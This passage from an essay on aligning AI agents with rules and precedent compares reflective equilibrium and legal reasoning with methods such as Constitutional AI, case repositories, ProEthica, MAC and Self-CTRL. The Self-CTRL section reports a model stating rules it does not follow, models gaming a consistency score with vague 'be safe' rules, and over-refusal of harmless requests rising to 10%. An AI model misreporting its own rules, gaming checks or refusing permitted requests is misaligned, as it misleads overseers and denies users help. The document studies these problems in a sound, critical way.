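The clinic's staff could begin with the policy on consent and the tuberculosis decision. They are still confident that the warning was right, because the household could hardly have protected itself without it. So they revise the policy to allow disclosure without consent when someone would otherwise face a serious infection and nothing less would protect them. Under the new policy, the agent still keeps the pregnancy secret. It also doesn't reveal the husband's HIV yet, because nobody has asked him to tell his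 wife himself.

Suppose the file also contains a decision to tell a 79-year-old man's daughter that he had cancer before anyone told him. The revised policy forbids this. Staff look for a difference that would justify another exception and consider his age, but they would not accept that reason if he were the one asking. They also remember that his daughter was shouting at the front desk and everyone wanted her to leave, so the decision was not a considered judgment. This time they keep the policy and mark the decision as a mistake.

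Rawls thought people could set aside judgments they make hesitantly. The philosopher Knight objects that the method already gives these judgments less weight, since people are more willing to abandon them. He adds that a hesitant judgment may capture something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality. If he discards every hesitant judgment at the start, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. A clinic that kept only unanimous decisions on file would lose the doubts of a nurse who disagreed.

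In what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, people match principles to their initial judgments with only small corrections. The wide version, which he preferred, includes the rival principles, arguments and background theories in the third step. It is unclear how much support moral theories add, since they presumably also grew out of judgments about cases. Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support independent of the judgments they are meant to back up. For example, a count of how many people avoid HIV tests when clinics inform spouses would easily meet this condition.

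Being free to revise both the rules and the judgments about cases also makes rationalization easier. The staff could have decided that the tuberculosis warning was the mistake and written an exception for anxious daughters. An agent should therefore only propose revisions, and a person should decide whether to approve them, with a record of what changed and why.

### Dworkin's principles and Sunstein's analogies

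Legal theorists have a similar dispute. Caputo contrasts Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges need moral principles to make sense of past decisions, with Cass Sunstein, who thinks they should mostly reason by analogy from those decisions.

Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who drafts several principles that might explain the precedents. He rejects any that do not fit most of the important decisions or that express no idea of justice. From the rest, he chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

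At the clinic, "Never reveal a diagnosis without consent" would not fit the tuberculosis decision, and "Families may know everything" would not fit the pregnancy decision. "Reveal only lung diseases" fits both but has nothing to do with justice. Two better candidates are "Reveal what people need to know to avoid serious harm" and "Reveal a diagnosis only if nothing less will protect people from serious harm". Both fit the earlier decisions, so Hercules would have to decide which is morally better. His choice would determine whether to tell the wife today.

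Sunstein doubts that people in a diverse society can agree on such general principles. On his account, judges compare cases and settle on a low-level principle, such as "Warn people who share a home with someone who has an airborne infection". One judge may accept this principle because warnings prevent illness, and another because the people in the home have a right to know. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people "agree on the result and on relatively narrow or low-level explanations for it".

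The low-level explanation gives people a shared way to extend a verdict to new cases, which commissioners don't have if they agree for different reasons. A newcomer who knows the principle about airborne infections can apply it to measles, but before applying it to HIV she has to decide whether airborne spread was the reason for the verdict.

Sunstein also thinks that general principles leave judges too free. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilization of a woman. Sunstein argues that Holmes reasoned from the general welfare and used analogies afterwards to justify the result. This is a fair warning about grand principles, but the analogies did not restrain Holmes either. They would have done so only if he had been obliged to consider opposing precedents. Sunstein later concedes that choosing between analogies requires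 some theory.

### Does the parallel with AI hold?

Caputo matches Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge outputs against written principles and using those judgments as the training signal. Pretraining corresponds to fit, since the model learns the patterns in past text, and later training on principles corresponds to choosing the interpretation that shows past decisions in their best light. Sunstein's theory corresponds to methods that align a model using decided cases.

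Caputo points out that the first comparison fails in one respect, because Hercules rejects interpretations that express no principle of justice, while a model in pretraining learns whatever patterns its data contains. A more basic difference is that a precedent deserves respect because a court with authority decided it, and most text on the internet has no such authority behind it. A verdict's fit with that text is therefore no reason to think the verdict is legitimate. The comparison works much better for an agent that retrieves decisions from a recognised body, such as a clinic's ethics committee.

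The parallel still helps identify what each approach lacks. Caputo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity. It detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers more control. They also warned that such a general principle leaves the AI to interpret it. Decided cases could narrow that interpretation.

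Caputo therefore suggests combining rules and cases. Anthropic had already collected suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to a constitution of 75 principles. In Caputo's version, a language model would also generate cases to which the principles apply, and the participants would decide them. If people who favoured different principles chose the same outcome in a case, that outcome would become a fixed point for the model to follow. Higher-ranking principles, such as protection for minorities, would settle conflicts between the others, and the public could correct both principles and cases through further deliberation.

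This proposal is untested. Its success would depend on recording why participants chose each outcome, because a verdict alone gives the model even less to extend to new cases than Sunstein's judges have. Beauchamp and Childress's doubts about ranking their own principles would also apply to this ranking.

### Building a file with experts and the public

The idea of aligning models with a shared collection of cases goes back to *Case Repositories* by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023). They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game with millions of players asks what the company's legal strategy should cover.

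In six online workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate. The options included refusing, giving general advice, citing specific laws and asking a follow-up question. They also named the features that affected their views. For the mobile game, these included whether minors play it, which states it operates in and what data its advertisers collect.

GPT-4 then varied one feature at a time. For example, in one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and edit cases that are unclear or make no sense.

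The experts' features offer a practical way to decide which similarities matter. The variations would also give the clinic the tests it needs, in which one relevant fact changes. But Feng and colleagues did not measure whether a repository improves a model's decisions.

Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, objects that letting experts choose the features excludes other people's views, and would instead start from principles chosen by the public. That may suit questions about values, but on legal questions it could miss features that only experts would recognize as important. For example, a lawyer knows that extra privacy laws apply to a game with child players, but most of the public does not. Public ratings have a related weakness, since people can find a response reassuring even if it cites the wrong law.

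Feng and colleagues intend the repository to work alongside written policies, but they do not say which prevails when the two conflict. Participants can edit cases, and new ones can be added later. Nobody has the job of overruling a popular but mistaken rating, so a clinic using this method would need to appoint someone.

### A professional code and its board

Engineers already have a body with that authority, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes ProEthica, a system in development that combines a language model with the society's code and the board's past decisions. SIROCCO, the program from 2003, used the same code and decisions from the same board.

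ProEthica retrieves precedents by comparing vectors and by using an ontology, a structured map of concepts in engineering ethics and the relations between them. The ontology should help when two cases involve the same duty but share few words. The model organises its output into facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion, and the system then checks it against constraints that encode professional norms.

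Rauch reports that in early tests the system found relevant precedents and its answers matched professional standards better than an ordinary language model's. The paper gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was or whether the code, the precedents or the fixed format produced it.

The final check seems to give the encoded norms priority over what the model inferred from precedents. This is sensible when a duty is clear, but engineers learn what their code requires partly from the board's decisions. If the board interprets a duty less strictly than the encoded constraint, the check could reject an answer that correctly follows the board's decisions until somebody updates the constraint. In the meantime, the engineer can overrule the system, since Rauch designed it to assist human judgment, not replace it.

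### Writing rules from labelled cases

A developer with decided cases but no good policy can have models write one. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, tested this on tagging private information in documents, where the line between private and public varies between fields. Their method, multi-agent constitution learning, starts with an empty list of rules and repeats these steps:

1. One model tags a batch of documents using the current rules.
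2. A program compares the tags with the correct labels and lists the errors.
3. A second model decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and another model drafts any new wording.
4. The first model tags the batch again. The change stays only if the score improves.

The program periodically scores the rules on separate documents and keeps the version that scores highest. The final lists had nine rules on average.

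The table gives F1 scores for a model with 14 billion parameters, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GEPA is an existing method that rewrites the whole prompt. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which the model also received the five most similar labelled documents.

| Method | Legal | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 50.1 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| Learned rules | 67.3 | 45.5 | 26.7 |
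| Learned rules, separate test | 72.2 | 48.5 | 16.3 |
| Learned rules and similar documents | 80.0 | 50.0 | 49.6 |

The learned rules clearly beat GEPA in legal documents and finance. Adding similar documents as cases to the rules tripled the healthcare score but barely changed the finance score. Thareja and colleagues used only 16 test documents per field, and the healthcare score for rules alone was 26.7 in one test and 16.3 in the other, so small differences mean little. The comparison also lacks a version with cases but no rules, so the rules may have added nothing once the model had the cases.

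The method also helped a 3-billion-parameter model choose software tools, raising its accuracy from 82% to 87.5%, compared with 86% for GEPA. But the claim that the method performs about as well as fine-tuning "without requiring parameter updates" is misleading. On legal documents, the same model scored 36.0 with the basic method and 56.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 59.0 only in a version that used documents from other fields to fine-tune the models doing the work.

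When a rule and a case conflict here, the case always takes precedence. This is dangerous if the labels are wrong or arbitrary. One of the learned healthcare rules marks "diastolic heart failure" in a patient's history as private but leaves out conditions with no stated subtype. Few patients would make that distinction, but the rule evidently helped the model match the labels.

Such a rule is at least easy to notice, and anyone can edit a list of nine rules without retraining the model. But if the developer runs the procedure again on the same labels, it starts from an empty list, and her edit may be lost. To make a lasting change, she has to correct the labels.

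### Bringing a model's rules and behaviour into line

A model can also break its own stated rules. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model answered that it would not respond to them, but when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it complied.

Their method, self-consistency training, asks the model for its rule and for a response to a request in separate prompts. Several AI jurors, each using a different ethical framework, score how well the response complies with the rule. Reinforcement learning then rewards better matches. The developer sets a number λ between 0 and 1 that determines which side changes:

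training objective = λ × (change the behaviour) + (1 − λ) × (change the stated rule).

The model learns to refuse the request about non-Western thinkers when λ = 1, and to state a looser rule that permits the request when λ = 0.

To test whether the rules had become more informative, Pres and colleagues gave them to another model, which wrote requests that Llama should refuse if its rules were accurate. The table shows how many of these requests Llama refused, and how many harmless requests from ordinary users it also refused.

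| Training | Refused as its rules predicted | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Change the rules (λ = 0) | 92% | 3% |
| Change both (λ = 0.5) | 91% | 7% |
| Change the behaviour (λ = 1) | 62% | 10% |

Changing the behaviour also cut the share of harmful requests that Llama obeyed on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, and changing both cut it to 3.5%. Pres and colleagues say in their abstract that this did not substantially increase refusals of harmless requests. A rise in such refusals from 1% to 10% would be substantial for a clinic whose patients ask ordinary questions about their medicines.

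Models could also be consistent easily by stating that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, and they did so, since almost any behaviour fits a rule that vague. To discourage this, the researchers made the model state what it would refuse, what it would write and under what conditions. They also chose jurors with conflicting frameworks, who are more likely to disagree about whether a response complies with a vague rule. These measures worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything in training, so its behaviour did not test the part of a rule about refusals.

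The higher scores mean that people can predict the model better, not that its verdicts are right. If the clinic's agent had learned to reassure every spouse, training with λ = 0 could teach it to say so openly. Staff could then see the problem and correct it, but the training alone would still leave the wife without a test.

The developer also chooses λ once for all conflicts, whereas the clinic's staff changed the policy to fit the tuberculosis decision but gave up the decision about the daughter to keep the policy. A developer could do the same by sending the worst mismatches to people, who would decide in each case whether to change the rule or the behaviour, and then training the model accordingly.
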